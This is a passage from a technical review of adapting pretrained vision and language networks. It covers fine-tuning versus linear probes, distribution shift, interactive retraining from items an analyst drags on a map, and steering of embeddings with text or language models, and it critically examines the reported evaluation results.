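Training the head first gave the best average in both columns and took about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. The plain linear probe's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was less consistent. Most of its seven-point lead on changed data came from three of the ten tests: the one with sketches (79.7% against 55.5%) and two of the ImageNet variations. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate when the new data closely resembled the old, in one case by 92.3% to 82.7%.

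Measurements of the features only partly support the proposed mechanism. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the two-dimensional example the feature for the new data did not move at all. The prediction about head-first training held up better, since that method moved both sets of features about 20 times less than fine-tuning did.

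Kumar and colleagues also varied the quality of the features. With a network from an older pretraining method, fine-tuning beat the linear probe on unfamiliar animals by 71% to 66%. An analyst whose data are far from the pretraining data may well have features that need improving more than preserving. If she also labels part of the collection she wants to sort, the adaptation gap is small. Kumar and colleagues cite Kornblith's team, who had found that without such a gap, fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 labels per class.

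Kumar, Shen and colleagues later found that the damage also depends on how the weights are updated. In newer image networks, they found that the first layer had much larger gradients than the others. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, uses one learning rate for every layer, so it changed the first layer too much. AdamW avoids this by scaling each weight's steps according to its recent gradients.

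One study fine-tuned seven networks on five datasets whose test data differed from the training data. Average accuracy on the differing data was 72.0% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. Freezing the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights in a vision transformer, raised the SGD average to 76.7%. For the largest network, tested on tumour slides from a hospital not used for training, freezing this layer raised SGD accuracy from 83.2% to 96.5%. Plain SGD had scored 99.4% on slides from the training hospitals, so a user without slides from another hospital would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

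The first layer's large gradients seem to come from pretraining with AdamW, since a ResNet pretrained that way had them and the same ResNet pretrained with SGD did not. Plain SGD often did best where the pretraining gap was small. Combining a frozen first layer with training the head before the other layers improved accuracy further.

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* examines a second possible cause of failure besides distortion, which is that networks tend to rely on the simplest features that fit the data. Training the head first does not by itself prevent this, because a head trained on biased examples can already be biased when fine-tuning starts.

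### Biases that pretraining does not correct

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry distinguish two ways in which later data can differ from the labelled data. In the first, the later data include things that the labelled data could not have contained, such as night-time photographs when all the labelled ones were taken by day. In the second, the later data contain the same kinds of things in different proportions. For instance, 90% of the cats might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors in the labelled data, with the reverse in the later data.

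Their theory uses the same fact about gradients as the argument about distortion. Consider a classifier with a single layer of weights. Training leaves it with

ŵ = w_data + w_start⊥

where the labelled data alone determine w_data, and w_start⊥ is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every labelled input. Pretraining can affect the result only through this second part, which matters only for inputs that point in new directions. For inputs like the labelled ones, the data decide everything, including any misleading pattern in them.

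To test this on real networks, the researchers plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on changed data for 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, and the results fell close to a line. They then measured how far above this line 55 pretrained and fine-tuned networks were. On sketches of ImageNet's categories, some were well above it. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs much like the originals, the best was only 1.8 points above it, although the largest network had a billion weights and had been pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

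The contrast was clearer with artificial changes. Pretraining helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had tints absent from training. It gave almost no benefit when a tint that predicted the label in training no longer did so, or when only the class frequencies changed.

In pathology, a pretrained network can help with unfamiliar colours in images from a new scanner, but probably not with a labelled set in which one hospital supplied most of the tumours.

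The remedy for the second kind is better labelled data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that very little may be enough. Their task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. Networks trained on it did badly on blond men. They made a small alternative set by taking photographs of women and editing a copy of each to change only the hair colour. Each pair showed the same person with blond and non-blond hair, so a network could not use age, hairstyle or anything else to predict hair colour.

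Fine-tuning a pretrained network on 64 of these edited images made it more robust than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, as measured by accuracy on the worst-performing group. The method worked for men even though the 64 images included none. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also became more robust, but needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy. Fine-tuning on the small set removed the bias, and pretraining made up for the set's lack of variety.

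The method requires the user to know what the misleading clue is and to edit the images convincingly. Changing hair colour is much easier than turning a tumour into healthy tissue. Balancing the number of photographs in each group is simpler but was less effective here. In a separate test on satellite images, starting from a pretrained network corrected largely different mistakes from retraining the last layer on balanced data, and doing both worked best.

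### Including specialist data earlier

Fine-tuning can also erase what earlier training added. For example, a network adapted to an analyst's field may lose some of that adaptation when she fine-tunes it for one concept. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this loss depends on when the specialist data first appear in training.

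Researchers pretrained language models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them further on texts about music, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, they also included music texts in the pretraining data, which made it more similar to the data used in the second stage. After that stage, all the models predicted music texts about equally well. After the chemistry stage, the models pretrained partly on music texts had lost less of their ability to predict them. The pattern was similar with other combinations of data and with models of a billion weights.

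The early group had seen more music in total, so the researchers ran a second comparison in which every model received each music text exactly once. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the second stage, but better after the final fine-tuning on chemistry. A test before that fine-tuning would therefore have favoured the models that later forgot the most.

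Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear model, in which a feature whose strength is exactly zero at the start of a training stage stays at zero, like the two zero weights in a row described earlier. If pretraining never created a feature for music, later training can fit music only by changing features shared with other subjects, and the chemistry stage then overwrites those features. Early exposure to music creates separate features that the chemistry stage does not overwrite.

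Someone who downloads a finished network cannot change its pretraining data, so this finding is mainly useful to developers. Users with access to general data can try replay, which mixes a little of that data into the specialist stage. Replay with 1% general text also reduced later forgetting of music in the small models, though the effect was weaker at a billion weights.

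## Tests of interactive retraining and text steering

Fine-tuning normally happens before an analysis begins and uses labelled examples. An analyst who is still working out her categories has no labels yet. Some tools therefore retrain the network while she explores, using the items she moves on a map of the data as training examples. Others keep the network's weights fixed and let her describe in words what the features should emphasise.

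### Retraining BERT from moved documents

*DeepSI*, which Yali Bian and Chris North presented in 2021, starts from the same kind of map as *DeepVA* but also retrains the network that produces the features. That network is BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 110 million weights, which gives each document 768 features.

After the analyst drags a few documents together or apart, the software looks for BERT weights w that minimise

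Σ_{i<j≤n} ( ‖y_i − y_j‖ − ‖BERT(d_i; w) − BERT(d_j; w)‖ )²

where n is the number of documents she moved, d_i is one of them and y_i is its new position on the map. With the new weights, the software recomputes all the features and redraws the map.

Suppose a user puts two articles on the same spot, but their features are 6 units apart. That pair adds 6² = 36 to the error. Training then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, working back from the last layer to the first, and adjusts all 110 million weights slightly to reduce it.

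### Sixty-two articles and a simulated analyst

Bian and North tested the tool on 62 research articles about risk factors for severe COVID-19. An expert had chosen 15 about cancer, 13 about chronic kidney disease, 23 about neurological disorders and 11 about smoking. On the first map, all four groups were mixed. The researchers dragged three articles from each group into a corner and updated the network once. The new map had four clear clusters, with every article in the right one.

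The researchers gave the same 12 moves to a version that kept BERT frozen and adjusted only one weight per feature. Its groups still overlapped, and further moves did not separate them. On an easier task, where the researchers moved only neurological and kidney articles, it placed the two groups on opposite sides of the map. The frozen features therefore held at least some of the information needed to separate the groups, and the reweighting may have caused part of the failure.

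The best evidence for retraining is that 50 articles nobody had moved ended up in the right clusters. However, this was a single trial with one set of 12 moved articles, chosen by researchers who knew the correct clusters.

In a larger test, a program took the analyst's place. The test used 1,821 film reviews (positive or negative), 1,452 papers from three visualisation conferences, and 2,389 newsgroup posts about cars, motorcycles, baseball or hockey. In each of 200 rounds, the program picked three documents at random from every class, set the distance between documents of the same class to 0 and all other distances to √2, and updated the model. It then predicted each document's class from its five nearest neighbours on the map.

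Retraining reached about 90% accuracy on all three collections. With frozen features, accuracy on film reviews rose only slightly and stayed below 80%, and the other two collections showed no clear improvement.

### Open mouths again

Lin and colleagues applied the idea to images in ImageSI, which retrains ResNet-18. They tried two losses, a loss being the quantity that training tries to reduce. One is the formula from DeepSI, which suits layouts where exact distances matter, such as an ordering from young to old. The other is a triplet loss, which suits separate groups. In its standard form it is

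max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where a is one of the moved images, p is an image from the same group, n is an image from another group, d is the distance between their features and m is a chosen margin. For example, a could be an open-mouthed shark, p an open-mouthed snake and n a closed-mouthed shark. If the snake is 3 units from a, the closed-mouthed shark is 2 units away and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. It falls to 0 once the closed-mouthed shark is at least 1 unit further away than the snake. The analyst does not have to name the groups, because the software counts images that she placed close together as similar and images that she placed far apart as different.

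The researchers moved eight open-mouthed animals to one corner and eight closed-mouthed ones to the opposite corner, with equal numbers of sharks and snakes in each. Reweighting frozen features produced a map that still mainly separated sharks from snakes. Retraining with the distance loss grouped most of the open mouths together, with a few errors along the boundary. Retraining with the triplet loss separated open from closed mouths and arranged the animals by species within each group.

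They then ran a simulated test on 40 images, ten for each combination of animal and mouth. Both kinds of retraining scored about 0.65 on the doubled silhouette scale, compared with about 0.3 for reweighting. A score of 0.65 means that an image is typically about 48% further from the other group than from its own.

ResNet-18's pretraining categories include several sharks and many snakes, so these images resembled its pretraining data. The task was new, however, because pretraining did little to train the network to tell open mouths from closed ones. ImageSI therefore shows that retraining can bring out a concept that pretraining neglected, but it provides no evidence about images unlike the pretraining data.

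### What the scores leave open

Neither study compared its tool with a linear probe, although the moved items could have supplied the labels to train one. Reweighting was the only baseline, so the results cannot show whether BERT and ResNet-18 lacked the concepts or encoded them in a form that reweighting could not use.

Both studies also scored the moved items along with the rest, which could make a large difference in the 40-image test. Suppose retraining puts the moved images exactly where they belong but learns nothing about the others, which end up halfway between the two groups. The map would score 0.11 if the program had moved five of the 20 images in each group, 0.38 if it had moved eight, and 0.60 if it had moved ten. Part of the improvement with more moves is therefore automatic, so a score of 0.65 is much more impressive when the program has moved only a few images.

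The problem is smaller in DeepSI's simulation. If each round's random draw ignored earlier draws, the program would have moved about half of the film reviews and 71% of the conference papers by round 200. But accuracy rose steeply and soon approached its peak. After 20 rounds, the program would have moved only about 6% of the film reviews, so memorising those reviews could not have raised the overall score much.

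A simulated analyst also differs from a real one because the program has access to every label, applies them consistently and never puts an article in the wrong corner. By round 200 it has supplied 1,200 labels for film reviews, counting repeats. That is far more than most people would supply by hand, and plenty to train a linear probe.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning Deep Neural Networks by Interactively Refining the 2D Latent Space*, evaluated retraining with separate test images. They trained a small network to recognise nine kinds of hand-drawn sketch, moved one to 30 ambiguous sketches on a 2D map of its features, and retrained it. Accuracy on the test set rose from 86.33% to 86.48% in one case and to 86.36% in another. The test set had 500 sketches of each kind, so these gains amount to about seven sketches and one sketch. The network had already learned the nine categories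 from labelled examples, which left less to gain than in a collection with a new concept, but the result shows that a convincing change on the map may barely improve accuracy on other data.

### Eight people and a list of keywords

Few studies in this field involve real people. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a survey of methods for drawing low-dimensional maps of data, calls for larger user studies whose participants have specific goals for exploring data.

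Zhu, Chen and Faust (2026), in *KeySI*, compared dragging documents, as in DeepSI, with sorting keywords. In their tool, the user groups words such as "hockey" and "playoffs" by concept, and the software finds documents that contain those words. It then calculates an average feature vector for each group and keeps a document only if it is clearly more similar to its own group's average than to any other group's. This removes doubtful matches, such as a crime report that mentions a baseball bat. The software trains BERT on the remaining documents, first with a triplet loss and then with a loss that pulls each group's documents towards their centre.

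Eight people took part, four of them doctoral students in computer science and four with no background in the subject. Each had up to ten minutes per method to convey two concepts, such as sports and computers, in a collection of newsgroup posts. All eight finished with keywords, in 3.35 minutes on average, but two did not finish with dragging, for which the average time was 7.30 minutes. Participants rated the workload at 1.75 out of 7 for keywords and 3.63 for dragging. All eight preferred keywords overall, although five thought dragging, which made them read whole documents, was better for understanding the topics.

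The difference in effort is large enough to be convincing even with eight people. However, the dragging interface had no search function, and adding one might have reduced the difference. The comparison also measured the effort of giving feedback, not the quality of the resulting maps.

Zhu and colleagues tested quality separately, using labelled collections. They reused the 62 COVID-19 articles, with keyword groups for smoking and cancer. The ordinary silhouette score for these two topics, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.06 to 0.97. For three pairs of newsgroup topics, it rose from 0.05–0.18 to 0.48–0.62.

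The COVID-19 score is less informative than it looks. Only 26 articles are about smoking or cancer, and nearly all of them probably contain one of the keywords, which included "smoking" and "cancer". Most of the scored articles may therefore have been training examples, even though Zhu and colleagues say that across their datasets most were not. A simple text search would probably have sorted these 26 almost as well.

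None of the eight participants was working on a specialist collection of their own. In a stronger test, medical researchers would sort articles by a distinction that matters in their work and has no obvious keyword. Some would get a linear probe trained on the same choices, and the scores would cover only articles they had not sorted.

### Would a mistaken grouping look just as tidy?

Suppose the analyst misunderstands the 12 COVID-19 articles and puts them into four meaningless groups. Her moves set the 66 distances between pairs of these articles. BERT has about 1.7 million weights per distance, so it can almost certainly fit her layout. The 12 articles would then form four neat clusters, and many of the other 50 might move towards whichever cluster they resembled.

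Neither DeepSI nor ImageSI tested this by moving items into random groups, so nobody knows how tidy the resulting map would look. This is a risk because people judge these maps by eye. Zhu and colleagues found that in open-ended exploration, participants generally stopped refining when the result was easy to interpret and matched what they had in mind. A map trained to reproduce a mistaken grouping could meet both criteria.

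The analyst can check the result by sorting 20 articles, moving only 12 and seeing where the other eight land. If the groups were meaningless, each of the eight would have about a one-in-four chance of landing in the right cluster, and six or more would do so only about once in 240 attempts. But if all her cancer articles came from one journal, the network could learn to recognise the journal's style, and held-back articles from the same journal would still land in the right place. Testing articles from other journals would reveal this error.

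Some tools limit how far a few examples can change the network. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Deep Clustering via Value Mining*, ask the user about 500 images from collections of 13,000 to 60,000. Their software chooses images near the boundary between two clusters, and the user says which of five nearby clusters each image belongs to, if any. Training on these answers alone could overfit the network to the 500 images and spoil groupings that were already correct, so they add a loss that preserves the network's existing assignments wherever its confidence is above 99%. This loss would also preserve any wrong assignments made with that much confidence.

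Zhu and colleagues tested a milder kind of error by adding one off-topic keyword to each group. Filtering out doubtful matches raised the share of on-topic documents by 12 to 21 percentage points, to between 61% and 93%. The filter uses BERT's original features to identify off-topic documents, so it would probably help least with concepts those features don't capture.

The effects of retraining also carry over from one question to the next. Lin and colleagues warn that unrelated or contradictory moves can leave the network with worse features. This is separate from the feature distortion that fine-tuning can cause on other data. An analyst can avoid the carryover by saving a copy of the original weights and starting each new question from it.

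### Explaining the groups to a language model

A language model can sometimes replace retraining. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, ask the analyst to group a few documents. A language model describes what each group has in common, then reads every other document and decides whether it fits one of the groups. If it does, the model writes a short note explaining why. The software turns this note into features and blends them with the document's own:

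E′ = (1 − α) E_document + α E_note

In a demonstration with 120 Amazon reviews, α was 0.75, so the notes counted three times as much as the reviews. The same reviews grouped by product type or by positive and negative opinion, depending on the examples.

Because the language model reads the full text of every document, this method can add a concept that the original features lack, but it also requires a lot of computation. In *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections*, Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026) reduced the model's work to a single request, in which it describes the groups. The software then combines the features of each description with the average features of that group's examples, and moves every sufficiently similar document towards the resulting point.

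The researchers tested this on about 5,000 COVID-19 articles in four categories. A program chose five example articles from each category. The table shows how much each method improved the map. Before these changes, the silhouette score, again doubled, was 0.435, and neighbour agreement, the average share of a document's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its category, was 0.779. Documents that a method left unassigned count as errors in the accuracy figures.

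| Method | Gain in silhouette | Gain in neighbour agreement | Assigned to the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads every article | 0.259 | 0.071 | 80% |
| Examples only, no language model | 0.248 | 0.010 | 64% |
| Descriptions only | 0.190 | 0.003 | 71% |
| Examples and descriptions | 0.302 | 0.023 | 70% |

Examples and descriptions together produced the best silhouette score and cost 2.5 cents, compared with $32.35 for reading every article, but reading every article put more of them in the right category. This is direct evidence that a map with more compact clusters is not necessarily more accurate. Pulling documents towards a few central points makes clusters more compact even when some documents are in the wrong one. About a fifth of the articles that the cheaper method assigned went to the wrong category, and on the map they would look as well placed as the rest.

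The examples-only version is a useful baseline for DeepSI. It uses frozen features and 20 examples, with no training, yet it raised the silhouette score nearly as much as a language model that processed every article. A retraining tool should at least beat this baseline on documents that nobody has moved.

### Guessing the analyst's criterion

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Drag, Infer, Reproject*, combine dragging images with a language model that can interpret them. After each drag, the model suggests what the user may be sorting by, such as mood or location. Once several drags give one suggestion enough support, the model labels every image accordingly, for example as "joyful" for mood, and the software moves images with the same label closer together.

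They compared this tool, CriterionSI, with ImageSI and reweighting on 72 photographs of people, sorted by mood (joyful, focused or relaxed). All the methods started from the features of EVA-CLIP, a much newer network than ResNet-18, trained on captioned images. After 40 simulated drags, CriterionSI scored 0.44 on the doubled silhouette scale, reweighting barely exceeded 0.1, and ImageSI levelled off between the two. Reweighting still did poorly despite the better starting features. Retraining from drags did less well on mood than it had on open mouths, perhaps because a mood has no single visible sign.

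The program dragged a different image each time, so by the end it had moved 40 of the 72, and the score included those 40. CriterionSI also had a list of possible criteria, drawn from the dataset's description or from a sample of its images, which may have made "mood" easier to guess. Labelling was the weaker step, since the score rose to 0.84 when the researchers gave the software the true mood of every photograph.

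When the program was meant to sort the photographs by action, the language model sometimes used body posture instead. The researchers saw no clear drop in performance, because the two criteria divide the photographs in much the same way. This is harmless for tidying an album, but it would matter if the analyst went on to apply the criterion to pictures in which action and posture are no longer correlated.

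### Steering an image network with a phrase

A text prompt can also change how an image network computes its features. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) starts from DINOv2, whose features tend to describe the most prominent object in a picture. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, for example, a remote control beside the cat has little influence on the features. The paper's method, SteerViT, lets the user type "remote control" to get features that emphasise it.

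DINOv2 divides an image into small squares and updates a list of numbers for each square, layer by layer. The researchers keep DINOv2 frozen, as well as the language model that encodes the phrase, and insert a small trainable module into every other layer. Each module computes

Z′ = Z + tanh(g) × A(Z, H)

Here Z holds the numbers for the squares, and H holds the numbers for the words in the phrase. A is an attention step that gives each square information from the words most relevant to it. The gate g starts at 0, and tanh(0) is 0, so at first the network behaves exactly like the original. The modules have 21 million weights in total and learn from 162,000 images and 2.28 million phrases by predicting which squares show the object a phrase describes.

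Ruthardt and colleagues tested SteerViT on 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene, using an image generator to add one of five objects to each, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen. Given one picture with a fruit bowl, the network had to find another among 495 candidates from the same kind of scene. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Ordinary DINOv2 features succeeded 43.7% of the time, and SteerViT succeeded 96.0% of the time when given the correct object's name. With the wrong name, SteerViT fell to 47.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from naming the correct object.

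When the researchers added the words only after DINOv2's last layer, the success rate was still 93.3%. The frozen output for the individual squares must therefore have already contained information about the small objects, which the scene had outweighed in the original summary of the whole image. For MAE, an image network pretrained differently, adding words after the last layer reached only 41.0%, compared with 74.9% when they entered earlier. Information in MAE's middle layers was apparently harder to recover from its last layer.

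SteerViT's advantage was smaller on unedited photographs. In a benchmark where the task is to find a picture with the same scene and a named object, it ranked the right picture first 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2 and 18.7% for a specialised method.

SteerViT's performance also depends on the wording of the prompt. In a test of telling one particular mug or shoe from others of its kind, DINOv2 scored 29.6% on a measure that reaches 100% when every picture of the right object ranks first. SteerViT scored 27.9% when given only the word "mug", slightly worse than with no words at all, and 58.1% when given a detailed description of the object. Versions of DINOv2 fine-tuned for individual objects scored 48.0%. Another AI model wrote the detailed descriptions from images of the objects, so part of the improvement came from that model's ability to pick out details.

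### A linear map for each attribute

Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, leave the image network untouched and change only its final features. The user types an attribute such as "colour" or "camera angle". A second, small network turns this text into a table of weights W and a list of constants b, and the software replaces each image's features v with

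v′ = Wv + b

For features with 768 numbers, W and b contain 590,592 values. Unlike reweighting, this formula can mix features, so it could compute the sum that separated open from closed mouths in the earlier example. A dozen dragged images could not determine so many values, but the small network has already learned from thousands of labelled images, and the analyst supplies only a word.

The researchers trained one such network on 19 attributes and tested it with features from CLIP. The retrieval scores in the table reach 100% when all images that share the query's value of the attribute, such as its colour, rank ahead of the rest. For retrieval, the software changed only the features of the query image, so a large archive would not need reprocessing. For clustering, it changed the features of all the images.

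| Collection | Retrieval, original | Retrieval, transformed | Clustering, original | Clustering, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes (colour, count, shape, texture) | 33.8% | 77.0% | 48.8% | 73.0% |
| People (action, location, mood) | 43.7% | 86.3% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| Film stills (camera angle, lighting and others) | 25.2% | 41.0% | 20.8% | 51.6% |

Clustering took less than a second. A method that fine-tunes CLIP for each request scored nearly as well on the artificial shapes (72.2%) but took more than four hours, which is too long for someone exploring a collection.

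These gains depend on labelled training data for the same attributes. Fioresi and colleagues also built a simple version that needs no training and uses only the names of each attribute's possible values, such as "red" and "blue". It raised retrieval on the artificial shapes to 43.8%, so most of the improvement came from the labels.

They also left out one colour at a time during training, then searched for images of that colour. The average score was 58.0%, compared with 93.9% when training had included the colour and 22.9% for the original features. Training on other colours therefore helped with the missing one, but unevenly. The score was 91.9% for green but only 33.1% for blue, because the method had difficulty distinguishing blue from cyan.

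### Concepts that neither network learned

Leaving out green is a mild test, because the small network had still learned the concept of colour and CLIP's own training data included green things. A harder test would use a concept that neither the image network nor the text encoder has learned. For example, a plant scientist might want to sort leaves by a new kind of lesion that her laboratory calls "type K".

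The transformation used by Fioresi and colleagues works only from the final features, so it cannot restore a distinction that those features have lost. SteerViT has more scope because its modules work inside the network, where the distinction may still exist. But a phrase that is the same for every leaf carries no information about any particular leaf, so it can only direct the network towards something that its layers can still detect in the image. Ruthardt and colleagues likewise describe steering as unlocking abilities that the frozen network already has.

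The features could also capture the lesion even if the text encoder has not learned its name. The encoder would still turn "Type K" into a list of numbers, but training would not have linked those numbers to a pattern in the image. A description such as "pale ring with a dark centre" might work better, as detailed descriptions did for mugs and shoes, but only if the scientist can put the difference into words.

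Given phrases such as "the anomaly in the bottle", SteerViT marked defects in images of factory products with a score of 82.1, close to the 84.5 of a specialised method, although it had never trained on such images. It did best on flaws in texture. It could not detect that a metal nut was upside down, because the nut had no visible flaw and the network had never seen how a correct one should lie.

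Fioresi and colleagues say that their method is limited by the attributes in its training data, and they leave entirely new attributes to future work. Neither study tested a concept that both networks lacked. The plant scientist can run a small version of that test herself. She could label 40 leaves, type her description and check whether it separates the two kinds of leaf better than an unrelated phrase does. She could then train a linear probe on 20 of the leaves and compare the two methods on the other 20. If the probe succeeds and the description fails, the features contain the lesion and she should steer with example leaves instead of text.
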